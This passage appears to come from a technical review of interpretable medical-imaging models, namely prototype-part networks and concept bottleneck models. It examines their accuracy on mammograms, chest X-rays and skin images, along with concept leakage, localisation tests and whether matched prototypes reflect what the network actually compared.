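*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees only the first two. De Santi, Piparo and colleagues (2024), in *Part-Prototype Models in Medical Imaging*, argue that the direct link between prototypes and classification prevents unfaithful explanations. That is true of the arithmetic that follows the similarity scores, but researchers need to test separately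 whether the boxes and scores mean what they appear to mean.

### Why medical images are harder than birds

For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird. A head or a wing therefore takes up a fairly constant share of the frame, and almost every photograph shows both. All the species have heads but differ in what the head looks like.

Medical findings vary widely in size. *XProtoNet* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares an enlarged heart, which a radiologist can judge only from the whole heart, with a lung nodule, which is a small spot. A patch small enough for the nodule covers only part of the heart, and one large enough for the heart would take in too much normal lung around the nodule. In the paper's test of a ProtoPNet-style network, the prototype for an enlarged heart covered only part of the heart, and a patient without the condition received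 a similarity score of 0.775 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Other findings are diffuse, such as the haze that fluid in the lungs can spread over much of an X-ray, but the maximum records only the best-matching position. To address this, *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes* (Santiago, Correia and colleagues, 2023) uses prototypes of whole images as well as patches.

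A finding can also be the absence of something. A collapsed lung leaves an area without the usual fine lung markings, and a well-defined breast mass has no spicules (thin lines radiating from its edge). "No fracture" is even harder to represent, because its prototype can only be a patch of intact bone. Finding such a patch is weak evidence, since a broken ankle also contains plenty of intact bone. The absence of a fracture can keep the fracture score low, but no patch shows that absence.

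Negative reasoning, which Chen and colleagues discourage, may suit medicine better than bird identification because doctors routinely rule diseases out. *FeaInfNet* (2023) describes a variant, NP-ProtoPNet, that keeps negative reasoning by fixing the last layer's weights.

Medical datasets are also small and full of shortcuts, which are image features that correlate with the diagnosis but are unrelated to the disease. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) first applied an unmodified ProtoPNet to mammograms. The model's predictions relied on parts of the image unrelated to the mass, even though its high validation accuracy suggested that it had learned medically relevant features.

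### XProtoNet: regions of learned size

XProtoNet diagnoses chest X-rays. Its main change is that it learns how large a region to compare. For each prototype, it computes an occurrence map, a grid of numbers from 0 to 1 that marks where the prototype's sign is likely to appear. It multiplies each grid vector by the number at the same position on the map and adds up the results to get a single vector for the region, whatever its size or shape. It then compares this vector with the prototype.

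The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. Each disease has three prototypes, and only these count towards its score. The logistic function turns each score into a separate probability, because a patient can have several diseases at once. A healthy patient has low scores for every disease, so the network needs no prototype of "healthy".

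Two penalties in training keep the occurrence maps useful. One penalises large marked areas, and the other penalises maps that do not resize along with the X-ray. The radiologist sees an outline around the positions where the map exceeds 30% of its maximum, rather than a box.

Kim and colleagues tested the change on a public set of 112,120 X-rays with labels for 14 findings. Using the same image network, XProtoNet reached a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.792 for the best fixed patch size. It scored higher on all 14 findings, though nearly half of the average gain came from hernia, where the AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.896. For an enlarged heart, the example that motivated the design, the AUROC rose from 0.853 to 0.881.

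### IAIA-BL: regions marked by a radiologist

Barnett and colleagues designed IAIA-BL to stop prototypes from relying on irrelevant tissue in mammograms. A radiologist marked the area showing the mass's margin on just 30 images. On those images, a new training term penalises prototypes of the correct margin type for any similarity to the image outside the marked area, and prototypes of other types for any similarity at all. On images without these marks, the network learns to keep its matches inside a box around the mass.

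Another change is to average over the best-matching 5% of positions (nine on a 14 by 14 grid) instead of taking the maximum. A prototype of spicules then scores higher when spicules appear at several points around the mass than when only one position matches. Barnett and colleagues also suggest that training becomes more stable because it no longer depends on a single position that can shift.

The network does not go straight to a cancer diagnosis. Eleven prototypes produce scores for three types of margin, and a separate last step combines these into a malignancy score:

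−16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

A fixed rescaling then turns this score into a probability. Barnett and colleagues train the last step separately so that the cancer labels can't distort the margin scores. A radiologist can therefore inspect the medical reasoning as well as the matches, including weights that a black box would not expose. One weight looks odd because indistinct margins count towards a benign diagnosis, although radiologists normally treat them as suspicious. The weight may partly reflect how the three raw scores vary together.

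Marking the margins improved localisation to the mass. Barnett and colleagues measured how much of each prototype's most strongly matching area lay within the mass, and found 94% for IAIA-BL and 51% for the original ProtoPNet.

### PIP-Net: fewer prototypes, learned partly without labels

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) argue in *PIP-Net* that a single prototype in earlier networks can represent several different things in the real world. Their network detects prototypes without computing distances. Each number in a grid vector corresponds to one prototype, and its highest value across the grid indicates whether that prototype is present.

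The network first learns its prototypes without using any diagnoses, through contrastive learning, which trains it to give altered copies of the same image similar descriptions. It then uses the diagnoses to fine-tune the prototypes and learn the last layer's weights, pushing most of them to exactly zero. Each prototype present in an image adds points to a diagnosis, as on a scoring sheet. If no relevant prototype is present, every diagnosis scores zero and the network can abstain, which ProtoPNet's softmax does not allow.

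*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) applied PIP-Net to one set of skin photographs and three sets of bone X-rays. The number of prototypes with nonzero weight ranged from 29 for ankle fractures to 119 for skin cancer. Ankle X-rays contained an average of 2.5 relevant prototypes, few enough for a doctor to check quickly, while skin photographs contained an average of 13.8.

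Nothing in an image is distinctive of health, so a network can easily learn to identify normal images by a shortcut, a feature unrelated to the diagnosis. Only eight of the ankle network's 29 prototypes counted towards a fracture, and the other 21 supported only "no fracture". On a set of X-rays from various parts of the body, most of the prototypes for "normal" showed bones and joints, but one showed rotated text.

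Learning prototypes before seeing any labels helps expose problems in the data. In the hip X-rays, one early prototype responded to text in the upper-right corner. In the ankle X-rays, a fracture prototype responded to casts and splints, which revealed follow-up images that should not have been in the set. Users can switch off such prototypes, or the faulty images can be removed before training.

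Other designs shorten the explanation. ProtoPShare lets several diagnoses share a prototype. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, so the explanation for one image is a path through the tree.

### Measurements and 3D scans

In some medical tasks, the network predicts a number instead of a diagnosis. For example, it might estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image, and a later section describes a study of clinicians that used this task. Such tasks have no classes for the prototypes to belong to, so the last layer has to work differently.

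The network could estimate a fetus's age by averaging the known ages of the fetuses its prototypes came from, weighted by each prototype's similarity to the new image. If three prototypes from 20, 24 and 30 weeks had similarities of 1.0, 3.0 and 0.5, the estimate would be (20 + 72 + 15) / 4.5, or 23.8 weeks. A clinician could check each comparison as before. But the average cannot fall outside the range of the prototypes' ages, so the network would underestimate the age of any fetus older than its oldest prototype.

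Barnett and colleagues suggest that a prototype for breast tomosynthesis, which builds a 3D image from many X-rays, could be either part of one slice or a small block of the volume. A block could show how a finding continues from slice to slice, but a doctor would have to compare two volumes instead of two pictures.

*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works on image slices. A separate detector finds a lesion in a slice, and ProtoPNet then classifies the cropped lesion as benign or cancerous. Only the classification comes with prototypes, so clinicians have no explanation to inspect if the detector misses a cancer.

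Berti and colleagues used a public collection of more than 22,000 scans, but only 200 had both a biopsy result and a radiologist's box around the lesion. They enlarged this set by taking seven slices from each benign scan and nine from each cancerous one. ProtoPNet classified 70% correctly. That is a weak result because 124 of the 200 scans were benign, so calling every scan benign would have been correct for 62% of them.

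### How accurate are they, and what labels do they need?

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet on bird photographs with six ordinary networks whose architectures it was built from. It was more accurate than two of them, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate than the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The table gives AUROC figures for medical images.

| Network and source | Task | Labels used in training | Prototype-part network | Ordinary network |
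|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, Barnett and colleagues | Margin type of breast masses | Margin type; box around each mass | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| IAIA-BL, Barnett and colleagues | Margin type of breast masses | The same, plus marked margins on 30 images | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| IAIA-BL, Barnett and colleagues | Malignancy of breast masses | The same, plus tissue diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| XProtoNet, Kim and colleagues | 14 findings on chest X-rays | Findings present in each image | 0.820 | 0.814 |

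The adapted designs perform roughly as well as ordinary networks, but the evidence is stronger for chest X-rays than for mammograms. Barnett and colleagues tested their mammogram networks on at most 78 images, and the uncertainty ranges for all the networks overlap. They also excluded masses with obscured or microlobulated margins, which made up more than half of the collection. Kim and colleagues tested on a far larger set of chest X-rays, but they took the ordinary network's result from another group's paper, so differences in training could explain the gap of 0.006.

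Radiologists who estimated the chance of malignancy for the same breast masses reached an AUROC of 0.91, higher than either network's. In classifying mass margins, IAIA-BL agreed with its reference radiologist more closely than radiologists agreed with one another in earlier studies. But the same radiologist had also labelled the training images, so the network could have learned that person's labelling habits.

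Without adaptation, ProtoPNet has done less well on breast images. Carloni (2025), in *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, concludes that prototype learning is effective for classifying breast masses, but the AUROC in his study with Berti and other colleagues was 0.719. The datasets differ, so this result can't safely be compared directly with IAIA-BL's, but 0.719 is low for a tool meant to help decide who has cancer.

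Nauta and colleagues report that PIP-Net classified skin lesions with 94.1% accuracy, but 88% of the test images were benign. The network correctly identified 67.0% of the cancers and 97.7% of the benign lesions. The researchers call this comparable to a published black box with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%. Their table treats benign lesions as the positive class, which reverses the usual meaning of the two terms, so the black box may have identified either 90% or 75% of the cancers. Either way, it identified a larger share of cancers than PIP-Net and a smaller share of benign lesions. A different cut-off might account for the difference.

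Prototype-part networks need much less labeling than concept bottleneck models. ProtoPNet, XProtoNet and PIP-Net can all learn from just the diagnoses for each image, which hospitals often already have. IAIA-BL needs a specialist to draw a box around each mass and name its margin, but the detailed marking covers only 30 images.

Extra labels may be worthwhile even if they do not improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues retrained XProtoNet with radiologists' boxes around some of the findings and forced the prototypes to come from inside the boxes. The mean AUROC was 0.850 with the boxes and 0.849 without them, on a different split of the data from the main test. The boxes did change which parts of the X-rays the prototypes showed, which a radiologist would notice but AUROC does not measure.

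## Do concept scores mean what their names say, and do they come from the right part of the image?

A concept bottleneck model bases its diagnosis on concept scores, but those scores may not measure the concepts they are named after. A score of 0.7 for "blue-white veil" might partly reflect the mole's size or come from a patch of skin with no veil on it. Whether a score measures its concept and whether it comes from the right part of the image need separate tests, because a model can pass one and fail the other.

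### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a skin model uses one concept, the blue-white veil, and two moles both have a veil. In the training images, melanomas tended to be larger than benign moles. During joint training, the concept predictor g learned to raise the veil score slightly for large moles, and the diagnosis predictor f learned to magnify the difference. To do this, f multiplies the score by 100, subtracts 60 and applies the logistic function.

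| Mole | Veil score | Total | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.62 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Small | 0.58 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The two moles get different diagnoses because they differ in size, which is not on the list of concepts. Both have a veil, so the veil cannot explain the difference. A dermatologist would read both scores as "probably a veil" and find nothing to dispute.

Anyone who inspected f would find a weight of 100 suspicious. But a three-layer f has no single weight linking a concept to the output, and a model with dozens of concepts could spread the same information across all of them in small amounts.

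*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) formally defines task leakage as occurring when the model's score for a concept carries more information about the diagnosis than the concept's true label does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Among moles that all have a veil, the true label is always 1, so it carries no information about which ones are melanomas. If half of them are melanomas and the score separates the two groups perfectly, the score carries one bit of information about the diagnosis, and all of it is leakage. The paper distinguishes this from inter-concept leakage, in which the score carries extra information about other concepts, such as a veil score that also reveals whether the mole has streaks.

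### The early demonstrations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) found that in a jointly trained network, the layers before the concept layer learn information about the final answer. Training the concept predictor g first, without showing it the final answers, might prevent this.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this fix is not enough. They had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no". With the true concept labels, f could have done no better than chance, which is 50% accuracy. But f reached 69% using the scores from g, even though g had never been trained to tell odd numbers from even ones.

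This works because a score reflects how closely an image resembles a 4, as well as whether it is one. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might score 0.03 where a 0 scores 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but f can use the difference to predict which digit the image shows. Mahinpei and colleagues got the same effect with meaningless random concepts, and it grew as they added more.

In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested an incomplete list of concepts. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no facts and made the correct answer "yes" whenever at least two were true. They gave the model concept labels for only two of the facts. When those two disagree, the third decides the answer, so the best possible AUROC from the two true labels is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing fact with an AUROC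 of about 0.75, so the model had encoded information about the third fact in the scores for the other two.

Patients would rather have the more accurate diagnosis that leakage can give, but leakage also makes the explanation wrong. In these experiments, the weights of f overstated the importance of one of the named concepts, so a doctor reading them would have learned something false about the disease. Mahinpei and colleagues do see a use for leakage during development. If soft scores (any value from 0 to 1) predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values do, the list of concepts probably needs revising, and a specialist can help find what is missing.

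Two papers support this account. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial datasets whose concept labels were uninformative by design. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while yes-or-no scores reduced it to about 50%, as expected with uninformative labels. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that training the label predictor f on the concept predictor g's probabilities improves the final predictions but corrupts the concept predictions. They also name an insufficient set of concepts as a cause of leakage.

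### Measuring leakage

These demonstrations used data in which the right amount of information was known in advance. Leakage is easy to miss in a real skin dataset because nobody knows exactly how much information the true concepts contain about the diagnosis, and because leakage does not make the model less accurate.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes LEAK, a score for how much better a model's learned concept scores predict the answer than the concepts' true labels do. The comparison starts with the concept whose true labels correlate least with the answer, then adds the next weakest concept each time. LEAK is zero if the learned scores never do better than the true labels, and near 1 if they do much better. In one of the paper's examples, a model recognises men in photographs by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept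 "young".

LEAK requires true concept labels, which many medical datasets lack or record poorly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the extra information directly. Its measure tracked leakage as expected in controlled artificial data, but the measure's stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. The paper leaves tests on real-world datasets to future work, so a figure for a hospital's model would be hard to interpret.

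*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler test, a benchmark built from pictures of cartoon robots. The task is to sort the robots into two fictional types by features such as foot shape. Because the researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, they know the true value of every concept and how much each one affects the type.

In one study, researchers trained models to classify robots, using either concepts that people might list after looking at some of the robots or concepts that software had labelled or chosen. They then replaced the models' concept scores with the true values. With the human-style list of twelve concepts, the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model rose from 77.6% to 85.7%. When CLIP had labelled the same twelve concepts, the accuracy of a label-free bottleneck fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing,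 which shows that its original accuracy had depended on something other than the concepts.

To confirm this, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own scores to yes or no, which doesn't change the findings it reports. For the models with automatically labelled or chosen concepts, accuracy fell about as much as it had with the true values. The researchers conclude that these models relied on leakage, and they report the same drop on two real datasets.

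A hospital could run the rounding test without any concept labels. Rounding also discards information about the model's uncertainty. Veil scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, for example, so a model might lose some accuracy even with no leakage. A large drop in accuracy is still a good reason to distrust the concept scores. The test might help explain why the breast ultrasound model of Zhao and colleagues diagnosed fairly well although it could barely detect its concepts.

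### What each remedy gains and loses

Joint training can reward g for leaking information. Soft scores allow this because g can encode extra information by varying a score between 0.5 and 1, while the concept still reads as "present".

Hard concepts remove most of the room for leakage by passing only 0 or 1 to f. In the example of the two moles, both scores become 1 and the information about size disappears. But f can no longer give a doubtful finding less weight than a clear one, which can reduce accuracy. Some information can also still leak. Ten yes-or-no values have 1,024 possible combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. The predictor g could also leak information through its mistakes, such as reporting a veil in melanomas that have none. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in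 Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls hard concepts an ad hoc limit on information and argues that concept embeddings, which replace each score with a vector, tend to make leakage worse.

In independent training, f learns from true concept labels instead of g's scores, so it cannot learn to treat 0.62 and 0.58 differently. If the veil had a weight of 1.5, as in the earlier worked example, the gap between the two moles' totals would shrink from 4 to 0.06. The drawback is that f never learns which of g's scores are unreliable. This drawback was small on knee X-rays, and some of the sequential model's advantage there might have come from leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only variant that meets all of their requirements. It seems the sensible default for a medical model with good concept labels.

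A side channel gives f the image features as well as the concept scores, so f is no longer limited to the information in the scores. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, argue that medicine needs this because concept scores alone discard useful information. On one set of skin images, a label-free bottleneck reached 93.6% accuracy and an ordinary network reached 99.1%. Their model joins the concept scores to the network's image features and feeds both to a final linear layer.

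This design undermines the explanation because one could delete the concept scores, adjust the remaining weights and get the same diagnosis for every patient. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the image features, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of the scores and the features together, so the result is still a weighted sum of the features.

Hu and colleagues noticed that slight noise in an image can change which concepts a model ranks highest. To stabilise the ranking, they add random noise to the input and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images. They treat stability as crucial to faithfulness. An explanation that changes at random is hard to trust, but a stable list of concepts could still have no effect on the diagnosis.

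Extra information does not reliably make up for a missing concept, either. In the robot benchmark, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was absent from the training data. One design with concept embeddings encoded the shape of these feet, and a separate classifier could recover it with 99% accuracy. But f had been trained only on embeddings of familiar feet and made little use of the new ones. None of the three designs with extra information beat an ordinary network, even when every listed concept was corrected.

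### When a vision-language model supplies the scores

Leakage means that a score carries information beyond its concept. When a bottleneck is built without concept labels for the actual task, the score may not detect the concept at all.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied post-hoc bottlenecks, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. The layer learns from a separate set of labelled examples or from labels generated by a vision-language model. The researchers call the layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the images of interest. This differs from the sense used so far, in which a score is faithful if it is what the model used, even if it is wrong about the mole.

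The first experiment replaced the named concepts with random weighted sums of the network's features, which had no meaning. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday things, rose towards that of the ordinary network as the number of random concepts grew. Bottlenecks with real concept names were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

Suppose, for example, that the network describes a mole with two numbers, a = 3 and b = 1, and a random concept layer computes 2a + b = 7 and a − b = 2. From 7 and 2, f can recover a and b and then diagnose exactly as the original network would. Labelling the first result "veil" and the second "streaks" does not change the accuracy. Real networks have hundreds of features, but these tend to vary together in a limited number of ways, so a modest number of random sums can be enough to recover them.

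A model can therefore diagnose accurately even if its concepts detect nothing. To check the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. They measured how often the concept scores were right and how well a trained f classified the objects. Then they replaced f with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes, which should work well if the scores mean what their names say.

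| How the concept layer learned | Concepts correct | Accuracy with trained f | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

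The trained f had nearly perfect accuracy for all six models, including one whose concepts were right little more than half the time, so the failures could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

The row with 25% random errors explains much of the rest. The concept layer still learned nearly the right thing because random mistakes cancel out in training, while mistakes that follow a pattern do not. If a vision-language model labels every image of water "boat", the layer learns to detect water under the name "boat". Similarly, if the model labeled every very dark mole as having a blue-white veil, the layer would learn to detect darkness.

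Grounding DINO, which locates objects from a text description, gets 85% of its concepts right, but its accuracy under the correct rule is nearly the lowest possible (guessing would get about 3%). Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that it had trouble detecting concepts that were present. Any one object lacks most of the listed shapes, colours and textures, so a layer that usually outputs "absent" will often be right. Medical findings are also absent from most images, so a developer should report how many of the true veils a model finds as well as its overall accuracy.

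The researchers also propose using the correlation between the labelling errors and the network's features as a warning measure. On average, this correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO, which would make that model the preferred source of labels, despite the 4%. The measure detects whether errors follow a pattern but not how large they are, so it can't be used alone.

Their other proposal looks more useful to a hospital. They trained a classifier to distinguish the images used for learning the concepts from the images in the actual task. The more easily it could tell them apart, the more errors the concept layer made, with a correlation above 0.9. A hospital could run this check without concept labels for its own images. So far, the evidence for it comes from a few artificial image collections, and the main experiments included no medical images. CLIP's poor detection of findings in moles,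 described earlier, is consistent with the correlation.

To control leakage, developers of these models can limit how many concepts contribute to each prediction. A model needs many random sums to recover the network's features, so one restricted to a few concepts should have to use informative ones. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses such a limit, which also keeps explanations short. But the limit fails if the labels already reveal the answer, as they did in the paper's experiment with random words.

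### Concepts that always appear together

Even correct concept labels can't separate two findings that always occur together. Suppose every breast lesion with a spiculated margin in the training set also casts a shadow, and no other lesion does. A network that detects only shadows would then predict both labels correctly, so training would not penalise it for scoring "spiculated margin" at 0.9 based on the shadow alone.

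Labelling by diagnosis, where every image of a disease gets the same list of findings, creates this situation deliberately. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) tested its effect on chest X-rays. When all X-rays of a class shared the same concept labels, the saliency maps for different concepts looked very similar, which suggests the model used the same features for all of them. When each X-ray had its own labels, the maps differed between concepts, although some still fell outside the regions that experts had outlined. The shared labels used in weakly supervised models, such as the class-level priors described earlier, may cause the same problem.

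Findings often occur together in real patients, so correlated scores are not evidence of a fault. Problems arise when a patient has one finding without the other. A test set should include enough of these patients to show whether one score can be high while the other is low.

### Testing where a concept score comes from

A score for "wing pattern" should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for concepts in bird photographs and found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg. This was true of both the independently and jointly trained models, so preventing f from exploiting leakage does not make g rely on the right part of the image.

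A map that happens to cover the right part of the image can also mislead. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that maps often highlighted the bird's eye, including maps for concepts other than "eye colour". The "eye colour" map would have looked right on its own. A clinician therefore needs to compare the maps for several findings in the same image before relying much on any of them.

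These studies rely on saliency maps, which may themselves be unfaithful. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining map-based measures with a test that changes the image. The study used images of animals and cars, along with 16,577 photographs of skin disease.

The map-based measures use the most active area of each concept's Grad-CAM map. They test whether this area contains a point that a person marked on the relevant part, and how much it overlaps a box around that part. One overlap measure divides the shared area by the total area that the two regions cover, and another divides it by the area of the box alone. If the box covers 100 pixels and the active area covers those plus 100 more, the first measure gives 0.5 and the second gives 1.0. The second would also give 1.0 if the active area covered the entire image.

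The other test is to black out the box and recompute the concept score. If the score for "black beak" barely changes when the beak is hidden, the network was relying on other parts of the image. This is much closer to a test of faithfulness, although a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training images.

Both kinds of test are weaker on the skin photographs because Jeon and colleagues marked the location of each lesion, not of each finding within it. A map for "scaling" passes if it falls anywhere on the lesion, and blacking out the lesion would remove the evidence for every finding. The tests can therefore show that a model used the lesion instead of the background, but not that it used the scales to score "scaling".

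### A breast ultrasound model trained on regions

Developers can also train a model to take its evidence from the right part of the image. Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, using only an outline of each lesion to derive two target regions. The lesion itself, slightly enlarged, was the target for concepts about shape, margin and echo pattern (how bright the tissue looks). A band of tissue just below the lesion was the target for enhancement and shadowing, which appear there because of how the lesion passes or blocks sound.

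The network computes a 14 by 14 map for each of 16 concepts. It averages the strongest quarter of the positions in each map to get that concept's score, and a linear layer turns the 16 scores into a diagnosis. Training uses two penalties to discourage activity outside a map's target region. One compares the average activity inside and outside the region, and the other depends on the share of all activity that falls outside it.

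The main measure of success, which the researchers call energy, is the share of a map's activity that falls inside its target region. A map spread evenly over the image would score the fraction of the image that the region covers. The table gives averages over five splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Measure | Ordinary network | Plain concept bottleneck | Trained with regions |
|---|---|---|---|
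| Energy inside the lesion | – | 0.149 | 0.815 |
| Energy inside the band below | – | 0.099 | 0.585 |
| Strongest position lies in the lesion | – | 21% | 92% |
| AUROC, concepts | – | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| AUROC, diagnosis | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.892 |

The plain bottleneck's low energy means that most of the activity in its lesion concepts lay outside the lesion, yet it diagnosed almost as well as the ordinary network. A radiologist who saw only its scores would not have known that the activity was in the wrong place.

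The gains in localisation are too large to be due to chance, but the gain in diagnosis could be. The plain bottleneck's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.040 across the five test sets, which is larger than the 0.023 difference between the two bottlenecks. Tonmoy and colleagues also shrank the lesion outlines used in training by increasing amounts, to imitate careless annotation. The AUROC fell from 0.892 with the original outlines to 0.853 with the mildest shrinkage, then rose to 0.878 with the next. This uneven pattern looks more like noise than a benefit of better regions, though the regions did not clearly harm the diagnosis.

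It is harder to tell whether an energy of 0.815 shows faithfulness. One reason to think it does is that the model calculates the concept score by averaging the map, whereas a Grad-CAM map is drawn afterwards and may misrepresent the network. The measurements also come from test images, so the model has learned to find lesions it had not seen before rather than just memorising outlines.

But energy is almost exactly what one of the penalties trained the model to increase. A high value shows that the training worked, but the model could have achieved it without changing which pixels it relies on. In a network like this, each position in the map contains information from a wide surrounding area, so a position inside the lesion can be active because of something outside it, such as a text label or a measurement marker. The researchers' three localisation measures all record where the map is active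 on unaltered images. A more direct test would be to black out everything except the lesion and check whether the concept scores stay the same.

The target regions are also too broad to distinguish most of the concepts. Shape, margin and echo pattern all share one region, so a network that detected only "looks malignant" could use that signal for all three concepts and would still get an excellent energy score if the signal was inside the lesion. Training with regions can help by discouraging a model from using the background, but it does little about leakage or correlated concepts.

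### Regions found by editing the image

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the circularity by training its model, GenCBM, without marked regions. After training, GenCBM finds the region for each concept by editing the image.

GenCBM relies on an encoder and an image generator. The encoder converts a skin photograph or chest X-ray into a code from which the generator can rebuild the image, and the concept scores come from this code. To locate a concept, GenCBM shifts the code to raise or lower the concept's score and generates a new image. It repeats this with larger and larger shifts, marks the pixels that changed most each time, and keeps those it marked at least five times. For a blue-white veil, a doctor would hope to see the bluish area fade and the rest of the mole stay the same.

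A doctor can judge more from an edited image than from a heatmap, because she can see what changed as well as where. For example, if reducing the "veil" score makes the mole smaller, the score has been tracking size.

A large shift can also change features that merely tend to accompany the concept. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore use gradual shifts. The edit shows which pixels the generator redraws when the code changes, but the concept score depends on which pixels the encoder used to produce the code, and these may differ. If the encoder had detected the veil partly from a ruler at the edge of the photograph, the generator might still redraw only the mole.

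The concept scores were about as accurate as those of existing models, with an average F1 of 0.63 on skin images and 0.39 on chest X-rays. An F1 of 0.39 means that many findings are wrong or missing, and marking a precise region does not make a wrong finding correct.

Fang and colleagues report that GenCBM localises concepts more accurately than the other models they tested, but they support this with example images and give no localisation score. The skin images came with human-marked regions for each concept, which one of the rival models had used in training. Comparing GenCBM's regions with the marked ones would have shown how well they match the findings. Showing that the model used the regions GenCBM highlighted would also require altering them in the original photographs and rerunning the encoder.

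## Does a matched prototype show what the network compared?

A prototype-part network might put a box on a new mole and show it beside a patch from an earlier patient's melanoma. The design doesn't guarantee that the two patches are alike in a way a person could see, or that the network computed the similarity score from the pixels inside the box, though a dermatologist will probably assume both.

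### Close in feature space, different to the eye

The network measures distances between vectors, which summarize the image in far fewer values. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, while a ProtoPNet vector holds between 128 and 512. If a vector held only two values, one for darkness and one for fine detail, a tuft of dark hair and an atypical pigment network might both become (0.8, 0.7). The distance between them would be zero and the similarity score would be at its maximum, even though a dermatologist would easily tell them apart.

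Training doesn't ensure that a person would see a likeness between a prototype and the patch matched to it, because none of the terms it minimises measures this. Chen and colleagues looked at the patches nearest to each prototype and found that they generally show the same feature, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. But those patches are the closest matches, and the match in a new patient's image may be much looser.

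*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that the explanation makes sense only if the patches the network scores as similar are the same ones a person would find similar. The researchers trained ProtoPNets on bird photographs and found that some patches with high similarity scores looked different to a person, while some that looked similar had low scores.

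Researchers added noise to photographs to get high scores for patches that look different from the prototype, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. They took 200 photographs that a network classified correctly and, for each one, tried to make any of the five best-matching prototypes match a different place more strongly. This worked on 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and the network still named the right species. Because the researchers searched deliberately for noise that had this effect, the experiment shows that such mismatches are possible but doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

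Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is closer to hospital conditions. They picked half of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed those species' training photographs as JPEG files, a change people barely notice. The networks were 80% to 82% accurate when the same species' test photographs were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test photographs. The other species' test photographs were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the compressed half, where accuracy must have dropped by roughly 60 to 70 percentage points.

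In Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, the similarity scores also fell sharply without the compression, and different prototypes scored highest. The networks had evidently been relying on compression artefacts, but the explanations showed only birds that looked alike. If most of a hospital's melanoma photographs came from one clinic that compressed its files, a prototype could match because of compression artefacts, and a dermatologist could not tell this from the patches.

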